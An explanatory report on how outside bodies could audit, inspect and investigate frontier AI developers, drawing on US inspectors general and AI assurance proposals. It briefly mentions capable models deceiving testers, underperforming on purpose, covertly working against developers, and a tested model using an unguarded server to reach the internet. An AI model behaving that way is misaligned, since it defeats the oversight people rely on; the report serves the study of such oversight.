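# Audits, inspections and investigations: how assurance bodies for frontier AI could divide the work

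## What are audits, inspections and investigations, and what does each examine?

Audits, inspections and investigations are three ways for an outside organisation to check an AI company's safety. Auditors examine a whole safety programme or organisation against stated criteria, usually on a recurring plan. Inspectors directly check one site or system as it is at that time. Investigators start from a particular event or suspicion and try to establish what happened, why, or who was responsible. An assurance body is an organisation that does such work from outside the company and reports to others whether the company's safety claims hold and whether it meets its duties. The three methods are much older than AI, and governments and private firms use them on hospitals, nuclear plants, aircraft makers and company accounts.

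### Frontier developers and their safety claims

This report concerns frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an AI system as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify. A company that stops improving its models can also lose its frontier status as others advance.

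The large developers have each written a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. A framework typically lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, and the safeguards that the company promises to have ready before proceeding. Brundage and colleagues looked at the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that they fully covered only one of four kinds of risk, the theft or sabotage of models and data (information security). The policies only partially covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

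Developers use these documents to support claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability, that a safeguard works, or that staff ran the required tests before a release. Outsiders have few ways to check these claims. Published reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers usually cannot tell whether the result holds beyond those conditions or whether the company softened a bad finding. Anyone can test the public product, but those tests don't cover systems that a developer uses only internally, which may be its riskiest, or less guarded versions it may offer to selected customers. Developers can also have good reasons for secrecy. Criminals and state actors already misuse AI, and developers withhold some details of the chemical, biological and nuclear threats they plan for to avoid helping attackers. Brundage and colleagues also worry that systems made of several interacting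 models are becoming harder to understand from their final answers, and that a very capable model might deceive its testers or perform badly on purpose.

According to the paper, most outside evaluators in December 2025 still had the same access as ordinary users. A few had more access under private contracts whose terms the public rarely learns, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they stand to benefit from more such work. Their central point still holds, because nobody can examine an unreleased system by testing a released one.

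### The three kinds of work compared

US inspectors general, who head independent oversight offices inside federal agencies, have some of the most settled terms for this work. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm 2023), a primer for Congress, compares their reviews by scope. An audit may cover an entire programme across many facilities. An inspection often covers one aspect of a programme, or one facility. An investigation examines the actions of an employee, contractor or grant recipient.

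He illustrates this with waiting times at hospitals for military veterans. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs audited waiting times and access to care at several facilities in one regional network. The office separately inspected access and quality of care at a single facility in Alaska. It also investigated employees at a medical centre in North Carolina who were accused of manipulating waiting times to meet their scheduling goals. The topic stayed the same, but the unit of analysis (the thing being examined) changed from a network to a single facility to a group of employees, whose guilt or innocence could not have been determined from the network's averages.

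Two of the terms need adjusting for AI. Inspectors general mostly investigate individual misconduct, but an AI incident may have no culprit, so "investigation" has to cover events as well as people. "Inspection" needs narrowing, because official usage can be too wide. CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation* (2020), from the council that sets common standards for inspectors general, treats inspection and evaluation as one activity and applies both words to assessments of any operation, programme or policy, which includes much of what auditors do. AOC OIG's *What We Do*, a web page of the inspector general for the agency that looks after the US Capitol, mostly keeps the word for checks of compliance with a law or policy. For AI, the narrow sense, a direct check of one site or system at one time, is worth keeping because it distinguishes what an inspector has observed directly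 from the records an auditor often relies on.

The table sets out how the three would differ at an AI developer.

| | Audit | Inspection | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the work** | A schedule, a legal duty or a contract; sometimes a request | A schedule, a new release, or a decision to visit at short notice | An incident, a complaint or a suspicion |
| **Unit of analysis** | The company or its safety programme | One site, computing cluster, model or deployed system | One event, or the conduct of particular people or of a company |
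| **Question asked** | Does the programme meet the criteria, and did staff follow it over the period? | Is this site or system, now, in the state that the developer claims? | What happened, why, and who was responsible? |
| **Evidence used** | Policies, decision records, samples of test results, interviews across teams | Direct observation, technical tests, current settings | Preserved logs and messages, witness accounts, a reconstruction of events |
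| **Product** | A report with findings, recommendations and a stated degree of confidence | A dated finding on the condition of one thing, with a list of defects | An account of causes or of conduct, often with restricted circulation |
| **Typical consequence** | Changes to rules and management, then follow-up | Repair and a repeat check, or a halt to use | Safety remedies; in cases of misconduct, discipline, penalties or prosecution |

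The top row is the least reliable way to tell the three apart. At EPA OIG, the inspector general's office of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a hotline tip, a request from Congress or the office's own initiative can start either an audit or an investigation. Consequences are a better guide. In Wilhelm's account, investigations can lead directly to criminal charges, repayments or dismissal, while audits and inspections often end in recommendations. That difference explains much of the secrecy around investigations. AOC OIG restricts the distribution of its investigation reports, which name their subjects, and EPA OIG typically will not confirm that an open investigation exists.

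Audits and inspections also differ in how much evidence they require. Wilhelm cites a 2007 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found that inspectors general must meet deeper requirements for evidence and documentation in an audit than in an inspection. CIGIE values inspections for their flexibility and timeliness. When an AI developer releases models every few months, an assurance body has reason to want both thorough evidence and quick, flexible work, but the same team will not always provide both. EXIM OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Export-Import Bank, also conducts "special reviews" of sensitive or emerging matters, which it counts as neither audits nor evaluations and staffs with mixed teams of auditors, inspectors, investigators and lawyers.

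### How AI writers use the word "audit"

Writing about AI uses these terms even more loosely. Brundage and colleagues formally define an audit broadly, as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They separate verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company, and they use "assessment" for either. Yet an audit at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies, is mainly an inspection by the definitions above. At this level, auditors check one particular system, typically over a few weeks. They query several versions of the model from outside, read a limited amount of internal material about it, and take most of the company's statements on trust.

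Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not accept such an engagement as an audit, but they include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. Some of the earlier proposals they build on also use "audit" broadly, combining governance audits, model audits and application audits.

This looseness can mislead readers who are not specialists. Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, but the auditors have promised much less than that. The same could easily happen with AI. A careful evaluator might report that in three weeks of testing from outside, the team found no evidence that one system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The three weeks, the outside access, the single system and the word "reliably" all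 limit that finding, but a customer who hears only that the company "passed an audit" learns none of those limits.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

CIGIE's standards require inspectors to set out an inspection's scope in a written plan, including the programme or part of a programme under review, the period, and the places. At an AI developer, there are six main candidates for the unit under review.

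The widest subject of examination is the company or its safety programme. The examiner asks who decides on a release, what information reaches them, what pressures they face, and whether the procedure followed in practice resembles the written one.

A site is narrower, and for AI the important sites are offices and computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which developers train and run models. Clusters hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy. Records of how clusters are used can also reveal activity that the company has not announced. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a developer cannot account for its own computing, it either does not fully understand what it is doing or may be misleading its auditors.

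A model is the trained network by itself. It is the right unit to examine for questions about ability, such as whether it can write working code to break into a computer. For these questions, evaluators often want a version without safeguards, to learn how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

A deployed system is a model plus everything the developer adds to it, including standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, search, memory, access to other software, usage limits and monitoring. Most users use models only in this form, and two systems built on the same model can carry quite different risks.

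An event is bounded more by time than by place. It may be a training run, a release or an accident, and it may involve several models and more than one company. The last unit is a person, such as an engineer who switched off a safeguard or an executive who signed a false statement. Auditors will interview many people who are not themselves being audited, whereas an investigation may be entirely about one person's conduct.

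Examiners should choose among these units according to the claim they are checking. If a developer states that its model lacks the knowledge to help design a pathogen, examiners need the model with its safeguards off. If the developer states that users cannot obtain such help, they need the deployed system, and an alarming result from the model without safeguards does not refute the claim. If it states that it never releases a model until the safety tests are complete, they need the programme and its records over a period, because testing the model cannot settle the matter. A unit at one company can also depend on a unit at another. For example, a hospital might buy an AI product from a small firm that built it on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the small firm would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model or system.

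### The abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a mismatch between the unit examined and the conclusion drawn. Someone examines one part of a developer, or a simplified picture of it, and judges the whole company's risk on that basis. The finding about the part may still be accurate. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when auditors look at the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers run many systems at once, including saved versions from different stages of training, research models, previews for business partners, variants for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good result on the flagship chatbot is not evidence about an internal tool that can change the company's own code.

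"Configuration drift" happens when the model stays the same but the setup around it changes over time. The developer might connect a new tool, relax a filter, or start sending some users' requests to a different model at certain hours. Small changes like these can alter how easily people misuse the system. An evaluator who tested last month's settings, or a test copy that never matched the live system, has therefore evaluated a different system from the one people use.

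The authors also warn that components can be safe individually but unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm when software lets it carry out a long task in many linked steps. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has alarming abilities. An examiner who looks only at components can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

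Their remaining case is a mismatch between security boundaries. A company may guard its public service well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the machines that store the weights less protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that the company as a whole is the most important level of analysis, and that auditors should study models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. They say that abstraction errors are predictable and not rare. They do not count the AI audits that went wrong in this way, and so few audits are on record that a count would hardly be possible. Their argument rests on how developers work, and it is a convincing argument against drawing conclusions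 about a company from a test of one model.

It is less convincing as a reason to always prefer the widest unit, since examiners can also make the reverse mistake of trusting each part because the whole looks well run. Company-wide auditors have to sample. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an audit at their second level, which takes months, cannot detect problems in systems or processes outside the sample. A company with an excellent safety programme can still have one badly configured machine, and the accident may happen there. Brundage and colleagues do allow audits of single components, provided the auditors frame their conclusions in relation to the company as a whole and list the assumptions that would make the component representative. That condition seems more useful than the general preference for breadth, since an examiner with a small budget can meet it.

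### Why AI units are hard to fix

Someone who inspects an AI system may be unable to return to the same system a month later, because developers keep training the model, rewriting its instructions and attaching new tools after release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a correct finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would have auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when a key condition fails. They also propose a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, since these change slowly. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review, and automated monitoring would track the settings and behaviour of the live service.

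The version of a model that evaluators receive before release may also differ from the version customers use afterwards, a problem financial auditors do not normally face. From the second assurance level upwards, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the two versions match, for example by developing a statistical signature that identifies the model.

One model can also run in many places at once. The same weights may power a chatbot, a programming assistant and a government customer's private service, and some customers hold a copy in a data centre they control. Each copy can have its own filters and permissions. Developers also offer versions that use more or less computing power on each answer, which affects what the model can do. To be usable, an inspector's finding therefore has to name the version, configuration, place and date as well as the model.

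Internal use is harder to examine because outsiders may not know about it. A developer can use a model in its own research without ever selling it, so no customers or independent researchers come across its faults. Auditors need a list of everything that exists before they can choose what to sample, and the developer writes that list. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that the company has left out nothing important. Computing records can partly solve this, since large training runs use a lot of hardware time and an unexplained gap in the records suggests an unlisted project. But this accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower assurance levels will have to rely on what the company tells them.

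### An invented example: no internet access during tests

Larkfield, a fictional developer, claims that its most capable model cannot reach the internet during tests. The claim matters because, with internet access, a model being tested for hacking skills could attack real computers or look up the answers and spoil the result.

Suppose Larkfield runs 200 tests of the model in a year on three clusters. It owns two and rents the third, where an outside contractor does the testing. All three block direct connections to the internet, but the test machines can fetch software from a company server that is connected. In March a test on the rented cluster keeps failing. An engineer opens a direct route to the internet to fix the test, closes the route two days later, and makes no record. Four tests run in those two days.

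The sentence mentions a model, but its claim is about the network around the model. Examiners could not tell from the weights whether a firewall was open. The wording also does not cover Larkfield's second most capable model, or make clear whether training counts as a test.

Auditors would begin with the programme, asking whether Larkfield has a written rule on isolation, who may grant exceptions, whether the rule binds contractors, and whether staff followed it throughout the year. They would also ask whether the rule is good enough, given that the software server is itself online. They could find something important, such as that the contractor never agreed to the rule. But they would probably miss the events of March. If they drew 20 of the 200 tests at random, they would have only about a one in three chance of picking any of the four that ran with the route open, and even then the paperwork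 would look like the rest.

Inspectors might visit the rented cluster in June. They would try to send data out by every route they could think of, read the firewall settings, and confirm that the model on the machines was the one named in the claim. They might find that the software server passes on almost any request, so a clever model could use it to contact the outside world. They would not have learned this from any policy document. But the route from March is closed by June, so inspectors testing the network as it is now would find nothing wrong there. The visit also leaves the two other clusters unexamined, and if Larkfield knew the date in advance, its staff would have had time to tidy up.

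Investigators would need a reason to start, such as a complaint in April from a website owner about strange requests from an address on the rented cluster. They would secure the logs before anyone could overwrite them, compare the times of the requests with the times of the four tests, and question the engineer and the contractor. They would try to establish whether the model or a person had sent the requests. They might also ask whether any manager knew of the open route when Larkfield next repeated its claim. Of the three teams, they would have the best chance of establishing that the claim was false for two days in March. But an inquiry that kept to its brief could explain accurately what happened in March and still leave the faulty server running.

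One team could also find a problem that another team should handle. An auditor reading the network records for some other purpose may notice that two days of records from March are missing. That is a ground for suspicion, but a review of the programme gives the auditor no particular authority to seize logs or question an engineer about misconduct. The useful step is a referral, which means formally passing the finding to a team or authority that can act on it. This works only if such a team or authority exists and is obliged to take the matter up.

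## How do government inspectors general divide the three kinds of work?

Since 1978, the Inspector General Act has placed auditors and investigators in each large US federal agency under one independent official, the inspector general. An auditor who finds signs of a crime can take them to investigators in the same office, and the inspector general must report suspected crimes to the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice. Wilhelm counts 70 statutory inspectors general in the August 2026 update of his primer. Their offices have had nearly five decades to work out which problems call for an audit, an inspection or an investigation.

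### The Inspector General Act

Some agencies had audit and investigation units before 1978, but those units could report to the managers whose programmes they examined. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the units that should have caught it. A House committee recommended putting audit and investigation under a single official who reported directly to the Secretary and ran no programmes. Congress created that post in 1976 and extended the model to 12 departments and large agencies in 1978. A statutory post is also harder to abolish. The Secretary of Agriculture set up an inspector general by administrative decision in 1962, and that post lasted only until 1974.

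The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* now contains the rules. The President appoints the inspector general of a large department with the Senate's consent, without regard to party and on the basis of integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigations. The agency head appoints the inspector general at 30 smaller bodies. An inspector general works under the "general supervision" of only the agency head or the next in rank. Neither may stop an audit or investigation or block a subpoena, although Wilhelm notes an exception in some cases for national security. Inspectors general hire their own staff. If the President's budget would substantially hamper an inspector general's office, the budget must include the inspector general's objection.

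Within the agency, an inspector general has a right under the U.S. Code to timely access to all records related to the agency's programmes, unless another statute expressly limits it. If officials unreasonably refuse, the inspector general reports this to the agency head. Since a 2022 amendment, the Code has also required a notice to congressional committees if the information is still missing 30 days later. Outside the federal government, an inspector general can subpoena documents and objects, and a court can enforce the subpoena. Inspectors general have no general power to compel witnesses to testify, though a U.S. Senate report backed a bill that would have added one temporarily. In many offices, investigators can also carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants.

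Each inspector general reports both to the agency head and to Congress. Twice a year, the office reports the serious problems it has found, the recommendations that the agency has not carried out, and any interference with its work. The agency head has 30 days to send this report to Congress and may attach comments. The U.S. Code provides a faster route, known as the seven-day letter, for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The inspector general reports these to the agency head immediately, and the head must forward the report to Congress within seven calendar days, despite having the most to lose from it.

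Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to make them. In most cases they must publish a recommendation within three days of sending its final version to the agency head. The agency then has six months to decide how to respond to an audit and a year from the report to finish acting on it. Items unfinished after a year appear in every semiannual report until the agency completes them.

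Inspectors general have less discretion over referrals. An inspector general with "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has broken federal criminal law must promptly tell the Attorney General, even if the evidence is well short of proof. At Larkfield, the fictional developer, an auditor noticed that two days of network records were missing but had no authority to pursue the matter. In an inspector general's office, that auditor could pass the matter to investigators under the same inspector general, and the office would have to notify prosecutors if the evidence met the threshold for referral. The prosecutors would then decide whether to bring charges. The office also publishes how many people it has referred and how many indictments followed, so Congress can check the results.

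### Separate divisions and separate standards

The Act requires the inspector general of a large department to appoint one assistant for auditing and another for investigations. It has no matching requirement for inspections, and offices organise that work in different ways. The office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), with about 1,600 staff, has a division for each of the three kinds of work.

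Each kind of work also has its own professional standards. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors general must follow the audit standards of the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These standards are known as the Yellow Book. GAO revised them in 2024, and the new edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. The main change is that audit organisations must now identify and respond to risks to the quality of their own work, whereas the 2018 edition relied more on a fixed set of controls.

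Inspections and evaluations follow CIGIE's December 2020 standards, known as the Blue Book. Investigations follow a third set, the *Quality Standards for Investigations*. Many descriptions still cite the 2011 edition, but CIGIE's *2025 Annual Report to the President* records a comprehensive update in fiscal year 2025. Investigators with police powers must also follow guidelines from the Attorney General.

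| | Performance audit | Inspection or evaluation | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards** | Yellow Book, 2024 revision | Blue Book, December 2020 | *Quality Standards for Investigations*, updated in fiscal 2025 |
| **Planning** | Written objectives, scope and methods, with an assessment of the risk of fraud | A written plan, with more freedom over method | A plan built around an allegation and the offence it might amount to, which changes as leads appear |
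| **Evidence** | Enough to support each finding, usually by comparing what should happen with what did, and explaining the cause and effect | Enough to support the findings, with lighter documentation | Strong enough for a court or a disciplinary hearing |
| **Independence** | Auditors look for threats to their independence, such as earlier work on the programme, and remove or reduce them | Inspectors must be independent of what they examine, both in fact and in appearance | Investigators must be free of personal and outside pressure; prosecutors decide on charges |
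| **Time taken** | Often more than a year | Weeks or months | Open-ended; leads, prosecutors and courts set the pace |
| **Product** | A report with recommendations and the agency's response | A report with recommendations, often shorter | A case file for prosecutors or managers; the public may see only a summary |

Audit and inspection standards often share a principle but differ in how much work they require to satisfy it. Wilhelm gives the example of quality control. The 2018 Yellow Book required an audit organisation to monitor the quality of its audits and summarise the results every year, and each audit needed a supervisor to track its progress and review the team's work. The Blue Book requires only "adequate supervision" of an inspection, so that everyone on the team understands its purpose, and no annual summary. Much of an audit's extra cost comes from checks like these, which make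 wrong findings less likely but also make audits slow.

Inspectors general also review each other's work. Since 1988 the law has required outside reviews of each office's compliance with audit standards, and only federal audit bodies may carry them out. Offices with police powers undergo a separate peer review. Offices that take turns reviewing each other have some reason to be lenient, but each must publish the results and list any reviewer recommendations it has not yet carried out.

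### How three offices chose

The State Department's inspector general relies on inspections more than most inspectors general do, because the department works through more than 270 embassies, consulates and other posts around the world. The Foreign Service Act of 1980 calls for an inspection of each post at least every five years, although Congress has often waived that timetable. In a report published in early 2011, inspectors said that the ambassador's confrontational style and long gaps in senior staffing had left major parts of the embassy in Luxembourg dysfunctional. Inspectors could learn this by visiting the embassy and interviewing staff. An audit of how the department manages ambassadors would have been unlikely to find it, because one small embassy would hardly affect the overall figures. An investigation would have needed an allegation of misconduct, and bad management is not usually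 an offence.

Such heavy use of inspections gives the department wide coverage but thinner evidence. The 2007 GAO review of this office found that evidence requirements were deeper for audits than for inspections.

HHS's evaluators chose speed over depth in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Over five days in March 2020, they telephoned administrators at 323 hospitals and asked what they were short of. The office published the answers in early April. The hospitals described severe shortages of tests and protective equipment, and the evaluators reported these accounts without trying to verify each one or judge the department's response. A full audit could have checked stock records against deliveries, but its results would have come too late to help move supplies that spring. President Trump called the report "wrong" and "fake", and about a month later he moved to replace Christi Grimm,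 who was running the office.

In September 2017 the Department of Education's inspector general published an audit of whether Western Governors University, a large private online university, was legally entitled to federal student aid. Under the rules at the time, a college became ineligible if more than half of its students took correspondence courses, which the law distinguishes from courses with regular and substantive contact with teachers. The auditors concluded that the university had crossed this limit in the year to June 2014 and recommended that it return about $713 million. An audit suited the case because the inspector general had to apply a legal criterion to a defined period and count students across many courses, and because a claim that large was bound to be challenged. Auditors don't make the final decision, however strong their evidence, and in January 2019 the department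 decided that the university need not repay the money. It cited unclear rules and the university's reasonable efforts to follow them.

Inspectors general tend to publish less about investigations than about audits and inspections. After investigating the North Carolina medical centre whose staff allegedly manipulated waiting times, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general published an "administrative summary" in October 2016. Named individuals were under suspicion, and publishing all the evidence could have harmed people whom the inquiry then cleared. The office had no such reason to hold back its audit and inspection reports on waiting times, which it published in March 2017.

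### The removals of January 2025

On the night of 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed as many as 17 inspectors general, including those at State, HHS and Education. Grimm, whom the Senate had by then confirmed, was one of them. By law the President may remove an inspector general, but he must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons in writing. Congress had strengthened these rules in 2008 and again in 2022, when it required a fuller explanation. Trump gave neither the notice nor the explanation.

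President Ronald Reagan had also dismissed inspectors general, removing 16 when he took office in 1981 and rehiring five after Congress objected. Eight of the officials dismissed in 2025 sued that year to get their jobs back. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. But she declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the President could give the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

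The ruling shows that the Act gives inspectors general little job security. The President must give Congress a month's notice and an explanation before removing one, which gives members time to object, but the Act does not set a fixed term or limit the grounds for dismissal. If a President gives no notice, a court may find the removal unlawful and still not reinstate the official.

At the end of September 2026, eight offices that had lost their inspector general that night still had no Senate-confirmed successor, including those at State and Education. The President had named candidates for four of the eight, but not for Energy, Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency or the Office of Personnel Management. An acting inspector general formally has the same powers, but one who hopes for the permanent post, or fears losing the temporary one, has a reason to avoid subjects that would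 anger the White House.

It is hard to measure how much the work has suffered. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) accuse the administration of starving the offices of resources, but they are the President's political opponents, so the accusation needs independent support. CIGIE points to productive work in the same year, including the largest criminal investigation in the history of the Federal Communications Commission's office and a tax review that identified millions of dollars in potentially fraudulent refunds. The staff, standards and legal powers evidently survived the loss of so many leaders. But a list of completed cases cannot show whether staff avoided opening an audit out of fear. The semiannual reports should describe any budget cuts meant to weaken an office, but an acting head under pressure would write those reports.

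### Stix's investigator institution

Some writers on AI governance have already looked to inspectors general as a model. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, outlines four roles that a new public institution for AI could take: coordinating the work of others, analysing information, developing policy, or acting as an "investigator". She uses the term broadly, for a watchdog that monitors, audits and investigates whether governments, companies and other organisations follow the relevant standards, procedures or laws. Her investigator would therefore do all three kinds of work that inspectors general separate. She thinks such a body is mainly worth its cost once binding rules have replaced voluntary principles, because it needs something definite to enforce.

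Besides US inspectors general, Stix cites two European bodies. The European Court of Auditors examines how the European Union has spent taxpayers' money and reports to its institutions and citizens. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints from citizens and organisations about misconduct by the EU's administration. In the Inspector General Act's terms, the Court does part of an inspector general's audit work, and the Ombudsman provides something close to a complaints hotline backed by investigators.

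Stix then discusses the choices that would determine how much such a body could achieve, including whether to have one large investigator or several specialised ones. She puts most weight on access to information, which could range from reading only what is public, or what the organisation under review chooses to hand over, to having a legal right to internal documents and data. She also sees a tension between access and independence, because an investigator needs up-to-date information from the organisations it must stay separate from. The Inspector General Act addresses this by making access a right, so an inspector general does not have to stay on good terms with an agency to see its files.

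Stix leaves open whether the investigator should also be able to punish. Inspectors general cannot punish, so they send suspected crimes to prosecutors and other findings to the agency head. This protects the people under examination from a body that both investigates and punishes, but it also lets the agency consider a finding and reject it, as the Education Department did with the audit of Western Governors University.

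For Europe, she imagines an agency, independent of the member states, that would examine the private firms certifying AI products for the EU market, to make sure they all apply equally high standards. Inspectors general review one another in a similar way. She also argues that public institutions for AI need their own computing power and technical staff, or they will depend on companies to tell them what is technically possible. An inspector general's office can do a great deal with accountants, lawyers and detectives, but a body that judges claims about what a model can do needs people who can test the model.

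Her paper sets out options and deliberately does not rank them. She published it in 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and it offers little evidence on how well her models perform. The removals of 2025 are directly relevant to one of those models and suggest that an AI watchdog's independence would depend at least as much on the rules for dismissing its head as on its powers to collect evidence.

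### The mismatch with private companies

Governments created all three public models to oversee government. The Court of Auditors audits the EU's own finances, the Ombudsman hears complaints about the EU's own officials, and an inspector general examines the agency it belongs to. An AI assurance body would examine private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which changes both how it gets information and who acts on its findings.

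When an inspector general requests a department's records, one part of the government is asking another for its files. A private company has its own property, trade secrets and constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, so an inspector general normally needs a subpoena to get its records, and the company can contest that subpoena in court. A subpoena can make the company hand over documents and objects, but it can't make the company let someone spend a week testing an unreleased model on its machines. An AI assurance body would need that kind of access routinely, so a law, licence or contract would have to grant it in advance.

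The reporting route is also hard to apply to AI companies. A seven-day letter works because Congress controls the agency's budget and can rewrite its powers. The head of an AI company answers to a board and investors, who may prefer to keep bad news private. A similar letter about an AI developer would need to go to a body with comparable power over the company, such as a regulator that can halt a release.

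Inspectors general sometimes examine organisations outside the government, mostly those that receive federal money. Wilhelm notes that they can examine contractors and grant recipients, and one examined Western Governors University because its students received federal aid. In 2014 Congress also authorised the Transportation Department's inspector general to oversee the authority that runs Washington's airports, which is not a federal body. If a department buys an AI system, its inspector general can likewise examine whether the supplier delivered what the contract promised. The inspector general would normally be unable to examine the company's other models, including those it uses only in its own research.

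## What does an audit of a developer's whole safety programme examine?

Auditors of a whole safety programme examine the developer's rules for severe risks, the decisions staff make under those rules, and the information that reaches the people in charge. Unless a law gives them powers like an inspector general's, auditors need the developer's consent, and the two sides settle much of what the audit can establish before it begins.

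NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a voluntary White House document in September 2026, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The pledge leaves open which of the two they will use. An evaluator might spend a month testing one model, while an auditor of the whole programme would also ask who saw the results and whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

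### Compliance and adequacy

Auditors need criteria to judge against. In a compliance audit, the criteria come from the company's own safety framework, and auditors check whether staff followed it. In an adequacy assessment, examiners ask whether the framework and safeguards would keep risks acceptably low if everyone followed the rules. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) cover only compliance in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They report that by May 2025 Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews.

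Some promises are so loose that a company can hardly break them. Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it could consult nobody and still comply. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as speculative, which leaves an auditor unsure what the company had to do when a model reached one. Homewood and colleagues propose replacing optional clauses with conditional ones, which name the circumstances in which the company must act.

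Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, promises to test every new model for hacking skills before release and to have its head of safety consider the results. It releases six models in a year. The auditors find six sets of results and six signed memos, all dated before the releases, so Larkfield passes its compliance audit. But the test has only 20 easy questions, the framework sets no score that would stop a release, and the head of safety has no power to delay one. An adequacy assessor would object to all three weaknesses. A competitor with a demanding test and a fixed stopping score might fail its compliance audit because it released one model the day before the last results arrived, even though its framework is better than Larkfield's.

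If customers see only "passed" or "failed", companies have a reason to promise less. A compliance result is therefore of little use to outsiders unless they can also read the company's promises, or a separate judgement on whether those promises are good enough.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess both compliance and adequacy, comparing companies with regulations and the best industry practice as well as with their own policies. Adequacy is harder to judge because, as they concede, no sufficiently detailed set of criteria is widely accepted yet. Auditors can check compliance against the text of a document, but to judge adequacy they have to defend a view about how much risk is tolerable, and two competent teams may disagree.

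Anthropic's current arrangements involve both questions. The company publishes Risk Reports that explain its decisions to keep developing and deploying models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and a separate governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve a report if the decision rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A compliance auditor could check for the two approvals, but whether the added risk was small enough to accept is a question of adequacy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states a general aim of submitting Risk Reports to independent outsiders, but the firm commitment GovAI describes applies only when Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar.

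Even a clear framework must be made more specific before anyone can test it. Auditors can break each promise down into controls, the specific policies, processes or technical measures that reduce a risk. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release. Auditors can mark each of these yes or no.

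Alternatively, auditors can grade the maturity of a process on a five-step scale. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous, the lowest grade means little or no forecasting. The middle grade, the usual target, means that staff forecast consistently and managers use the results. Either method makes a vague promise easier to check, but a company could hold every meeting on the list and still have a wrong safety case.

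### Scope and access

The contract sets the audit's scope, including the risks, systems, offices and period covered. A contract limited to "released models" would exclude anything Larkfield uses only in its own research. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope, because important problems may emerge only after the work has begun.

A broader audit is technically harder to carry out. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, adds sources of variation to the result. This is a reason for evaluators to keep individual tests narrow, as OpenAI's recent agreements with four outside organisations do. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that might covertly work against their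 developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

These are substantial assignments, but ITPro mentions none that covers who may approve a release or how staff handle exceptions. The same article reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Auditors would need to examine how managers at several levels of the company treated warnings over a long period, because no test of a model could settle that allegation.

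The evidence for such a question varies in how much it reveals and how sensitive it is. Homewood and colleagues begin with organisation charts and board minutes, which show how a company intends to govern itself. Process documents and approval emails show whether a procedure exists, and interviews and message threads show how people carry it out. System logs and the auditors' own tests can show whether a technical safeguard works. From the charts and minutes alone, auditors could confirm that Larkfield has a release committee, but they probably couldn't tell whether its members had seen all the bad results.

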